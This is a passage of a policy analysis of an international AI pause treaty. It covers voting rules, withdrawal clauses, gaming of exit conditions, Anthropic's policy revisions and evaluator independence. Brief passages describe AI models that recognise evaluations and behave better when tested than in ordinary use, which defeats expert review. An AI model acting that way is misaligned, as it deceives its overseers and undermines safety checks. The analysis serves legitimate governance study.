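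Diplomacy is slow. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention after two and a half years, and the American government took more than three years to write a review policy for a few kinds of experiment. Setting the conditions for ending an AI pause would be harder, so negotiators could reasonably ask for five years. They could still require a first draft of the conditions after 18 months, using whatever evidence existed, and revise it every year. Creating the organisation before the pause began would also help, so that it did not spend the first year of the pause hiring staff.

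Safety research might also go faster than Finke's timetable assumes, since existing models can already do some of it. The parties should therefore be able to accept the conditions early and relax the cap as soon as developers meet them. Scher and colleagues worry more that a pause would be too short. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race but might not be enough. They expect governments to want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly. The problem could take decades to solve, and a plan that lasts at most seven years doesn't allow for that.

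Changing what happens when the parties fail to agree might do more good than changing the number of years. If they were deadlocked at the end of the term, the limit on effective compute could rise by one small step, with inspections and safety tests still in force, and they would meet again a year later. A government that wanted unrestricted training would gain little by stalling, while one that wanted a permanent pause would have a reason to negotiate, because the limit would rise each year the deadlock continued.

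One of those automatic steps could be dangerous. Governments that share MIRI's view of the danger would rather leave the cap unchanged, and given their assumptions, they would be right. They might still accept the compromise if the other major power refused to sign an open-ended pause.

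## Who decides: voting rules, vetoes and withdrawal

Somebody has to decide whether developers have met a condition for raising the cap. Negotiators could give that decision to all the parties, to a large majority of them, to the two leading AI powers, to a body of experts, or to experts and governments together.

| Who decides | Who can block a rise in the cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All parties, by consensus | Any party | One small state can prolong the pause |
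| A supermajority of parties | A large enough minority | An outvoted great power may leave |
| The United States and China, each with a veto | Either of them | Nobody else has a vote |
| A body of experts | Enough of its members | The experts may share a mistake, or governments may ignore them |
| Experts propose and states approve | Either group | A safe rise needs two approvals |

Consensus gets much harder as the number of parties grows. Suppose each government independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to a safe rise. Two governments would both agree 98% of the time, but 190 would all agree only about 15% of the time. These odds are only illustrative, because real governments influence each other. A lone holdout can also demand favours for its vote.

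A supermajority rule solves the holdout problem by letting most states overrule the rest. But if the majority overruled the United States or China, that country could leave and resume training, which is the main argument for giving both a veto.

### How MIRI's governing body changed

MIRI's first draft treaty relied on voting. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten members would be elected for two-year terms. Technical staff could propose a new compute cap. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide.

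Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have raised the cap worldwide even if the United States and China both objected. Exempting a single training run required two-thirds of the council, a higher threshold than raising the cap for everyone.

In the later draft, Scher and colleagues replaced this council with the two-member council of the United States and China. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve a change, and that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The two governments would jointly appoint the Director-General of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Neither government could dismiss the Director-General on its own, which gives the office some independence, but either could block a second term.

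The two vetoes are better at keeping the treaty's cap unchanged than at maintaining the level of safety, because better algorithms allow more capable models under the same cap. A government that wants such models never has to vote for a higher cap, since it can veto every reduction. The Director-General's emergency changes, which would usually be reductions, lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, so either government could use its veto to end those too.

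Drafters who fear that limits will be lifted too early would do better to require both governments' consent to raise a limit, but let either one keep an emergency reduction in force. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal similarly reversed the usual veto, so that one country could bring sanctions back.

### Whether a governing body is an exit plan

Some critics object that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. Many of them favour a "controlled takeoff", in which governments stop the race but let developers keep building more capable AI as long as people can control it. They want safety researchers to study these models and use them as assistants, and they think MIRI's restrictions would slow the research that could end the pause. They also doubt that a decades-long agreement would survive, because such regimes often broke down in war games some of them ran.

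Defenders of the draft reply that its plan for ending the pause is to let the governing body decide. Once developers produce credible safety cases, the body can judge them and raise the cap. Its members will know far more by then than anyone drafting a treaty today, so writing detailed criteria now would give a false sense of precision. In the meantime, safety researchers who need more computing power can ask the body for it. The critics answer that a body approving development step by step would be running a controlled takeoff, which they themselves had proposed.

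The defenders have a reasonable point about knowledge, and Finke's plan to write the conditions later rests on the same idea. But their reply covers only who decides, which works if Washington and Beijing interpret the evidence the same way. If only one of them finds a safety case convincing, the pause continues, and the draft gives them no agreed standard to argue from.

The best-known plan for a controlled takeoff, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a similar gap. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in 2026. According to Semafor, it advocates American and Chinese cooperation on a temporary pause in frontier research. Each country would be able to destroy the other's AI computing capacity, but would lose its own if it did.

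The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes this threat in detail but gives no procedure for settling disputes before someone carries it out. In the scenario, a training practice is banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. Two countries have no tie-breaker, and neither would want to give others the deciding vote. The critique also argues that nuclear deterrence differs because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the evidence of dangerous AI would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

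One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author also argued that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation if every country could see how the others trained their models. That may be true, but a government is unlikely to let a rival hold its economy hostage without knowing how the two would resolve a disagreement.

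### A council of 15 experts

Voting rules can be compared with a simple model. Suppose 15 experts vote on whether to lift a pause, and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. If lifting is unsafe, each has a 30% chance of voting for it anyway. If it is safe, each has a 70% chance. When m votes are needed, the chance that the council lifts the pause is

P = Σ C(15, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to 15,

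where p is 0.3 or 0.7 and C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i experts out of 15.

| Votes needed | Chance of lifting when unsafe | Chance of lifting when safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 72% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 30% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 1 in 70 million | 0.5% |

A simple majority makes much better decisions than any single member. If lifting the pause requires 12 votes, the council almost never lifts it too early, but it also keeps the pause in place in 70% of the cases where lifting it would be safe.

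The better rule depends on how harmful each error is. If the pause is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to lift, the 12-vote rule does less harm on average than a simple majority when lifting too early is more than about 13 times as bad as waiting until the next vote when lifting would be safe. Frequent votes also favour the 12-vote rule. If the experts judged the question afresh every year, the 12-vote rule would have about an 83% chance of ending the pause within five years if that were safe, and about a 0.05% chance if it were unsafe. A simple majority would have about a 23% chance of ending the pause in that time if it were unsafe.

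But experts seldom judge a question afresh, and they seldom judge it independently of each other. They read the same papers and rely on the same tests. Suppose that in one case out of five, a single piece of evidence decides all 15 votes, and it points the right way 70% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time, but the council does much worse:

| Votes needed | Chance of lifting when unsafe | Chance of lifting when safe |
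|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 6% | 72% |
| 12 | 6% | 38% |
| 15 | 6% | 14% |

Under the 12-vote rule, the risk of lifting the pause too early rises about 650-fold. Requiring more votes barely helps, because all 15 experts make the shared mistake. A model that recognises when it is being tested could cause this kind of mistake, since every expert would see the same misleadingly good results. Giving the experts different evidence, such as audits by separate teams using separate methods, would help more than adding experts or requiring more votes.

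Shared interests can distort the result in either direction. Suppose five of the 15 members want training to resume and always vote for it, while the other ten judge independently. A simple majority then requires only three votes from the ten, and members would lift the pause about 62% of the time when resuming is unsafe. The 12-vote rule requires seven votes from the ten, which reduces that chance to about 1%. But under that rule, four members who always vote against lifting the pause can keep it in place forever. Under a simple majority, the same four would reduce the chance of lifting the pause when resuming is safe from 95% to 57%.

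The strict rule therefore protects well against members who want to resume, but badly against members who never want to. If the council only advises, governments can overrule a stubborn minority, but also a correct one. Expert opinion is difficult to measure, and these calculations assume that members vote honestly.

### Changing limits by vote under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can change binding limits by vote without negotiating a new treaty. Under Article 2, a party can propose an "adjustment" to the schedule for any ozone-damaging chemical the protocol already covers. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

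The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no legislature has to ratify it. Expert panels assess the limits at least every four years and advise the governments, which make the decisions.

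The procedure allowed quick changes. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They have made these changes by consensus, but a state that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

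An AI agreement could borrow the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments. The Protocol's parties can adjust limits on listed chemicals by vote, but adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In an AI agreement, a vote could raise or lower a compute cap, while a new kind of restriction, such as a limit on running existing models, would need ratification by each state it bound.

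However, the ozone adjustments mainly tightened limits, while ending a pause means loosening them. A state that is outvoted on allowing AI it considers dangerous may believe its population is at risk, and would find that much harder to accept than losing some money because a limit was too strict. The United States and China would also be less willing to be outvoted on frontier AI than on refrigerants.

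### Leaving the agreement

A government that dislikes a decision may try to leave. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, and Finke considers three of its articles:

- Article 54 allows a state to leave as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 applies when a treaty has no exit clause. A state then cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.
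- Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A state can use it only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform.

Finke thinks a state's most likely reason for invoking Article 62 would be that a country outside the agreement had gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But negotiators already worry about that possibility, so a government would find it hard to argue later that nobody had foreseen it. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that legal scholars also disagree about how far the article applies in practice.

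Most arms control treaties avoid these arguments with an "extraordinary events" clause, which lets the departing state judge for itself whether events are serious enough to justify leaving. When President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he said it hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states. He also cited how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse ten years earlier. Russia could not make the United States prove that these events were extraordinary enough. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and the next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear arms treaty.

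In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A pause agreement should at least specify that a suspended notice expires, so that a state that later decides to leave must serve the full notice period again.

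Domestic law can also slow an exit. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should have as much say in leaving an agreement as it had in joining it. Under that principle, a president could not withdraw from a Senate-approved pause without Congress, as Bush did from the missile treaty. Some countries already enforce such a rule. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but a court there ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. The government revoked the notice in March 2017. Helfer (2019) discusses this case in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*.

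The MIRI draft combines an extraordinary-events clause with exit terms stricter than any its drafters found in earlier treaties. A departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment during the notice period. After it left, other parties could sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country, but nobody could safely enforce them against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest that worried parties could place important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them if the owner withdrew.

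Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is weak support, because Japan ended it by giving notice. Without a withdrawal clause, a great power that wanted to leave would probably leave anyway, and the others would lose the warning that a notice period provides.

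### How much notice a state should give

Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to train before that country catches up.

In this scenario, a signatory that noticed the construction after two months and gave notice at once could resume training two months after the rival's site opened. With the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft, it would have to wait until ten months after the opening. Finke adds that the shorter notice period assumes signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent outsiders' gains in computing power. Good monitoring of chip sales would therefore weaken the case for it.

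Four months is a fairly short notice period by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. They link long notice periods to a weaker incentive to free-ride, meaning to benefit from other states' restraint without sharing the burden. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on this argument and adds that long notice should discourage sudden, opportunistic exits. According to Helfer, Koremenos later found that treaties are more likely to have long notice periods when each party is tempted to break the rules while the others obey.

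A pause creates that temptation, so this research supports a longer notice period than Finke's. The Vienna Convention sets a default of twelve months' notice for an implied right of withdrawal, but Huysmans and Crombez report that notice periods differed from twelve months in more than half of Koremenos's sample.

A long notice period also allows time for a change of government. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined 107 days later.

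Finke's short notice period protects a departing state from an outside rival, while MIRI's long one is meant for the opposite risk, that the departing state itself threatens the remaining parties. An agreement could address both by requiring twelve months' notice, reduced to four if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a site large enough to break the cap. A state that only wanted to win a race against the other parties would have to wait the full year. The parties would need to agree in advance on what evidence counted, or the exception would be as open to interpretation as "extraordinary events".

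### States without frontier laboratories

Most countries have no company training frontier models, but a catastrophe caused by AI would probably affect them too. Under MIRI's tentative draft, every party had one vote at an annual conference that set overall policy and elected ten of the 15 council members. In the later draft, parties outside the council may recommend changes, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions, but it need not follow their advice.

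The two-member council can amend the agreement by consensus, so a country such as Brazil could be bound by terms it had never accepted. If it withdrew, it would have to give up its large chip clusters. It is hard to see why many governments would sign this, though Scher and colleagues expect that fear of superintelligence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions would persuade them.

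Some of these countries have leverage. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that those countries could call leading researchers home. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit states with this kind of leverage. Countries that could disrupt the agreement would then get seats, and a poor country with as much to lose from a catastrophe would still have no vote.

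Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a similar trade-off for a joint project to build AI. A smaller coalition would be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and less likely to stall in the Security Council, but it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China. MIRI's two-member council includes China but has the same legitimacy problem.

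A compromise modelled on the Montreal Protocol's double majority could require both a majority of the states with frontier laboratories and a majority of those without to approve raising the cap. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would mean both, so each would keep its veto. The other states would gain a collective veto but could not raise the cap on their own. How they would use that veto is unclear. Some might want a longer pause because they would gain little from faster development, while others might want new medicines sooner or fear falling further behind.

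The United States and China would probably resist giving other countries a veto over their industries. They might accept a weaker right, under which a majority of the other parties could delay an increase in the cap by six months and demand a second expert review. This right should apply only to increases, because the technical body might need to lower the cap in an emergency, when a vote among 190 governments would be far too slow.

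## Gaming and lobbying over the exit conditions

Companies and governments with a stake in when a pause ends will try to influence the decision, whoever makes it. Finke expects companies that want to train larger models to work hard to meet the relaxation condition, whatever its drafters intended. Others may spend money to keep the pause in place even after safe development becomes possible. Precise wording doesn't prevent gaming, because a condition that is easy to check is also easy for developers to target.

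### Meeting a condition without the safety

The most common way to game an exit condition is to train to the test. A developer that knows roughly what evaluators will ask can train its model on similar questions until the score rises, but the model may behave no better elsewhere. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic trained a classifier against the jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. If the government had required only that this jailbreak no longer work, Anthropic would have met the condition no matter how many other jailbreaks remained.

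A developer may also be able to choose its evaluators. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any one evaluation because evaluators make mistakes, and the mistakes are independent. A developer that hires five evaluators and submits only the most favourable report then has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass to submit (1 − 0.9⁵).

Companies can also define a commitment narrowly, or measure themselves against an easier one. OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-level access.

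Finally, a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can pass without being safe.

### How much of a high score to believe

A simple model shows how far gaming should lower confidence in a good result. Suppose a model's score is its true safety plus a gaming term, which covers everything that raises or lowers the score without changing safety. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, so zero stands for the average model, and they are independent. The expected true safety of a model that scores m is then

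E[safety | score = m] = m × σ²ₛ ÷ (σ²ₛ + σ²ᵍ),

where σ²ₛ is the variance of true safety and σ²ᵍ is the variance of the gaming term. If the variances are equal, the expected safety is m ÷ 2, so half of the model's apparent margin over the average is illusory. Models reach the top of the ranking partly because they are safe and partly because gaming helped them, and anyone who picks high scores picks both.

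The table measures scores in standard deviations of true safety.

| Gaming variance ÷ safety variance | Share of the margin that is real | Expected safety at a score of 2 | Chance that a model scoring 2 is less safe than average | Score needed for an expected safety of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 80% | 1.6 | 0.02% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 8% | 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.4 | 33% | 10 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2 | 42% | 20 |

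Regulators could raise the pass mark to compensate, but this would hold back many safe models. With equal variances, about one model in 44 has a true safety of 2 or more, while only about one in 430 would score 4 or more.

Adopting a test as a treaty condition would probably also make it less reliable. Developers gain little by gaming a test that is only a research tool, but once passing it allows a company to train a much larger model, those willing to game it will try much harder, and the gaming variance will grow. A good record from before the treaty would so overstate how well the test would work afterwards.

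Assuming a normal distribution may be too optimistic, because a developer that obtained the questions in advance could get a perfect score with a very unsafe model. The highest scores might then be the least reliable.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Sometimes the developer can change the condition itself. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it replaced the pause pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The table compares the May 2025 wording with version 3.0.

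| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Stopping work | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay as needed if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if it falls short of competitors that all have strong safety measures |
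| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic is well ahead |

By 2026 the sentence about pausing training no longer had any effect, because Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. The general promise mattered more because it would have applied to the next level, ASL-4, which Anthropic had left largely undefined.

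Even that promise had an escape clause in a footnote. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second version also allowed it whenever a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore weaker than many people believed, and GovAI notes that Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest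 safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new policy also states that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) quotes an interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

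Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, was less comfortable with the change. Painter told Time that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with capabilities, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). That gap is a reason both to doubt that the old policy was workable and to want a pause.

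After Anthropic revised its safety policy, GovAI's analysts worried that it had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic's new reports and goals relied mostly on its own account of its progress. But the analysts became more positive as they studied the new policy, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. The old policy, they said, had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

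The later history of one threshold shows how definitions can change. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, though it found this increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a new one: AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April the company clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise be.

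Each change has a reasonable justification. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says has been difficult to define. But all three changes reduced the number of situations that count. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay and its automatic requirement for outside review apply only around models that cross this threshold. In April, the company added a partial safeguard by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, request an outside review at any time.

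Anthropic published the text of its February revision and its reasons, and it says it rejected the quieter option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, so it would be unfair to call the revision gaming. But the company could still rewrite the condition just as it was about to become burdensome. In a pause that covered every developer, the argument about rivals would be much weaker, but the thresholds would be just as ambiguous.

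Anthropic has continued to pause voluntarily since dropping the pledge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company may extend the current delay in training its next model if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind a short delay. However, Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is good enough.

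### Lobbying, capture and threats to leave

Under a treaty, a company would have to persuade governments to change the condition, and it would probably have more success asking for a small change to a definition than for an end to the pause. Few voters would follow an argument about whether a threshold refers to researchers' productivity or to the pace of AI progress. Pressure for such changes tends to grow when a rule starts to constrain companies, and OpenAI was rewriting its own safety framework while its largest training run was on hold.

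The timing of lobbying would depend on whether the pause had a fixed end date. Finke points out that such a date gives everyone who wants to influence the renewal a moment to coordinate around. Without one, lobbyists would have to keep up their efforts for years, which would favour large companies with permanent staff in Washington and Brussels.

Companies could also influence the expert body that judges the evidence, even without bribing anyone. Its members would depend on the companies for data and access to models, and many would have worked for them or hope to later. An expert who often found a company's evidence inadequate might lose the access needed to do the job. Governments could prevent some of this by legally requiring companies to provide access, but they could not easily stop experts from considering their job prospects at those companies.

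A great power can apply stronger pressure by threatening to leave. If its departure would harm the other parties ten times as much as weakening the condition, they would do better on average to give in whenever they thought there was more than a 10% chance that the threat was genuine. A government could therefore get its way with a threat that everyone thought was probably a bluff, and then try it again. The parties could make bluffing less useful by agreeing in advance not to change any condition while a withdrawal notice was running, but a government that wasn't bluffing would still leave.

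### Pressure to keep the pause in place

Some people, companies and countries would gain if a pause continued after AI had become safe to develop. A cap would protect companies that already had the best models against newcomers, and a country that was behind could use the time to catch up. Inspectors, evaluators and some safety researchers would owe their jobs to the pause. Other opponents of lifting it would have no financial interest but would think that nobody should ever build superintelligence, so no test would satisfy them.

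Opponents of resuming development could tighten the conditions each time developers met them. Selective reporting would help these opponents as much as it helps developers. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent evaluations, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one, and opponents could publicise only the failure.

Opponents of resuming could also dispute good evidence indefinitely. Anthropic's biological tests showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. When evidence is that inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses, and during a pause that would usually be the side that wanted to resume. Opponents could ask for another long study after every inconclusive one. Some of these requests would be justified, so the parties should not ignore them all. As with dissent on an expert council, they could investigate only objections that named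 a specific fault, and could also ask for an experiment that would settle the matter.

If the condition for resuming were five years without serious harm from AI, someone could restart the count by staging a single incident in the fifth year, as Finke fears. A staged incident would be hard to recognise because malicious actors already cause many real ones. The parties could exclude deliberate attacks from the record, but the record would then no longer cover misuse, one of the main dangers. A safer rule would be to investigate each incident and restart the count only if investigators found that it revealed a real weakness.

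Developers would probably have much more money to spend than their opponents, but keeping the limits in place by default would help the opponents.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence against training to the test is to keep the tests secret and replace them regularly. However, a developer that fails a secret test cannot check it for mistakes, and the public cannot judge whether a test that a model passed was hard enough. Evaluators could at least publish tests once they stopped using them. Writing new tests for every round is expensive and makes it harder to compare results between years. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a developer can record the questions if evaluators run them on its computers. Evaluators could avoid this by testing the model at a neutral site, but the developer would then have to send them the model's weights, which are among the developer's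 most valuable secrets.

Using several tests makes gaming harder if the tests have different weaknesses. Suppose real safety and gaming account for equal variance in the scores on each test. Averaging four tests then raises the share of a high score that reflects real safety from 50% to 80%, provided the effects of gaming are independent across tests. If those effects have a correlation of 0.5, because some tricks work on several tests, the share reaches only 62% with four tests and cannot exceed 67% however many tests are used. Four versions of the same behavioural audit would therefore add less than one audit combined with an examination of the model's internal activity and a search for planted faults. Requiring a model to pass every test would be stricter than averaging, but if each test wrongly failed 10% of safe models, four independent tests would hold back about a third of safe models.

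Fixing conditions before anyone knows the results stops both sides from changing them to suit the results. But the parties may then be stuck with a bad condition, as Anthropic came to think it was when its thresholds had been written for much weaker models. The parties could allow changes but apply them only from the next round of tests. For one round, evaluators could also report results under both the old and the new wording. If Anthropic had reported both in 2026, readers could have seen whether any later model crossed the threshold the company had dropped.

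Publishing the reasoning behind each decision lets outsiders notice when the result depends on a changed definition. Anthropic's public change log does this fairly well, and is why anyone can trace how the research threshold moved. But detailed reasoning can also help attackers and competitors, so companies remove parts of it. In July, citing the sensitivity of some information, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing full copies of its risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers who examine a report must also assess whether its redactions are justified, which gives readers some protection against a company that removes inconvenient evidence.

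### How independent AI evaluators are

Ideally, neither side would pay the evaluators. Governments could charge every developer a fee, pool the money and let an international body assign evaluators, so that no developer could choose a lenient one or drop a strict one. That body would need enough expertise to judge the evaluators' work. It would also have to guarantee their funding for some years after the pause ended, or they would have a financial reason to prolong the pause.

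Current arrangements are a long way from this. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The letter says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings, though it does not rule out payment. Anthropic also says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the large consulting firm Accenture. Whether Accenture meets the letter's standard depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

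Critics think these rules are too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. The head of one, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in the forum's detailed standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Although a company cannot pay for a good report, the standard does little to stop it from deciding which evaluators to invite back.

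Others suspect evaluators of the opposite bias, so the same organisation can look both too friendly to AI companies and too alarmed about their products. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman also criticises those ties, and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims".

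These ties give evaluators a motive for bias, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding. METR and Redwood Research, for instance, disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, even though doing so did not favour OpenAI. Softened findings, or tests that evaluators chose not to run, would be harder to detect because no public record would show them. Independence would not be enough either, because an honest evaluator can still get the wrong answer from a poor test. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation.

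Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers forbid financial interests, family or romantic relationships and shared homes, but not friendships. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet accountants' standards. A treaty could let experts with such ties give advice without a vote, and make voting members wait two years before joining a developer. It would have to pay voting members enough to accept the wait.

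Until there are enough experts without conflicts of interest, the parties could use evaluators with opposing ties. One might come from a list approved by developers and another from a list approved by supporters of the pause, and both would publish their full reports. A pass from both would be more convincing than a pass from either alone, because at least one of them would have had a reason to look for faults.

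## How an open-ended pause loses legitimacy and compliance

If the exit conditions remain in dispute, the pause continues. It can then fail without a vote or a notice of withdrawal, as governments gradually stop enforcing limits that their citizens no longer see the point of or that other governments seem to be ignoring.

### Why support wears away

At the start of a pause, its drawbacks and benefits are both hypothetical, but the drawbacks become easier to see with time. Companies would describe the medicines that their next model might have helped to find, and patients waiting for those medicines could campaign for that model. If the pause prevented a catastrophe, its defenders could never prove that one would have happened. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, list slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks.

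Governments also change. The United States holds five presidential elections in twenty years, and a president who inherits a pause may not share the fears of the one who signed it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives changes of leadership as one reason to doubt that a pause could last for decades. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was not writing for the company.)

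Suspected cheating weakens a pause even if nobody is cheating. In an example from Carlsmith, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Each country then does best by holding back, as long as it expects the other to do the same. A country that was sure of winning any race and cared only about avoiding extinction should hold back if it thought its rival was more than 20% likely to do so. If it also cared about who ended up in charge, it would need more confidence that its rival would hold back. Every suspicion that inspectors fail to resolve reduces that confidence.

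As training gets cheaper, more countries and companies can afford forbidden runs. Carlsmith calculates that if training efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Even if a pause slowed this progress, the two leading powers would need a growing number of others to cooperate.

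Finally, people tolerate a sacrifice more readily if they can see it ending. Carlsmith expects trouble ending a pause, because an international body could approve a larger training run only after seeing the methods behind it, and a country may refuse to show those methods to a rival's experts. The body could not then approve the run, and to the public the delay would look much like a failure of the research, or like proof that nobody intended to end the pause.

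### How long a pause might survive

If a pause has the same chance, h, of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. At a 5% yearly risk, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. The table also shows a 2.5% yearly risk, and a risk that starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year.

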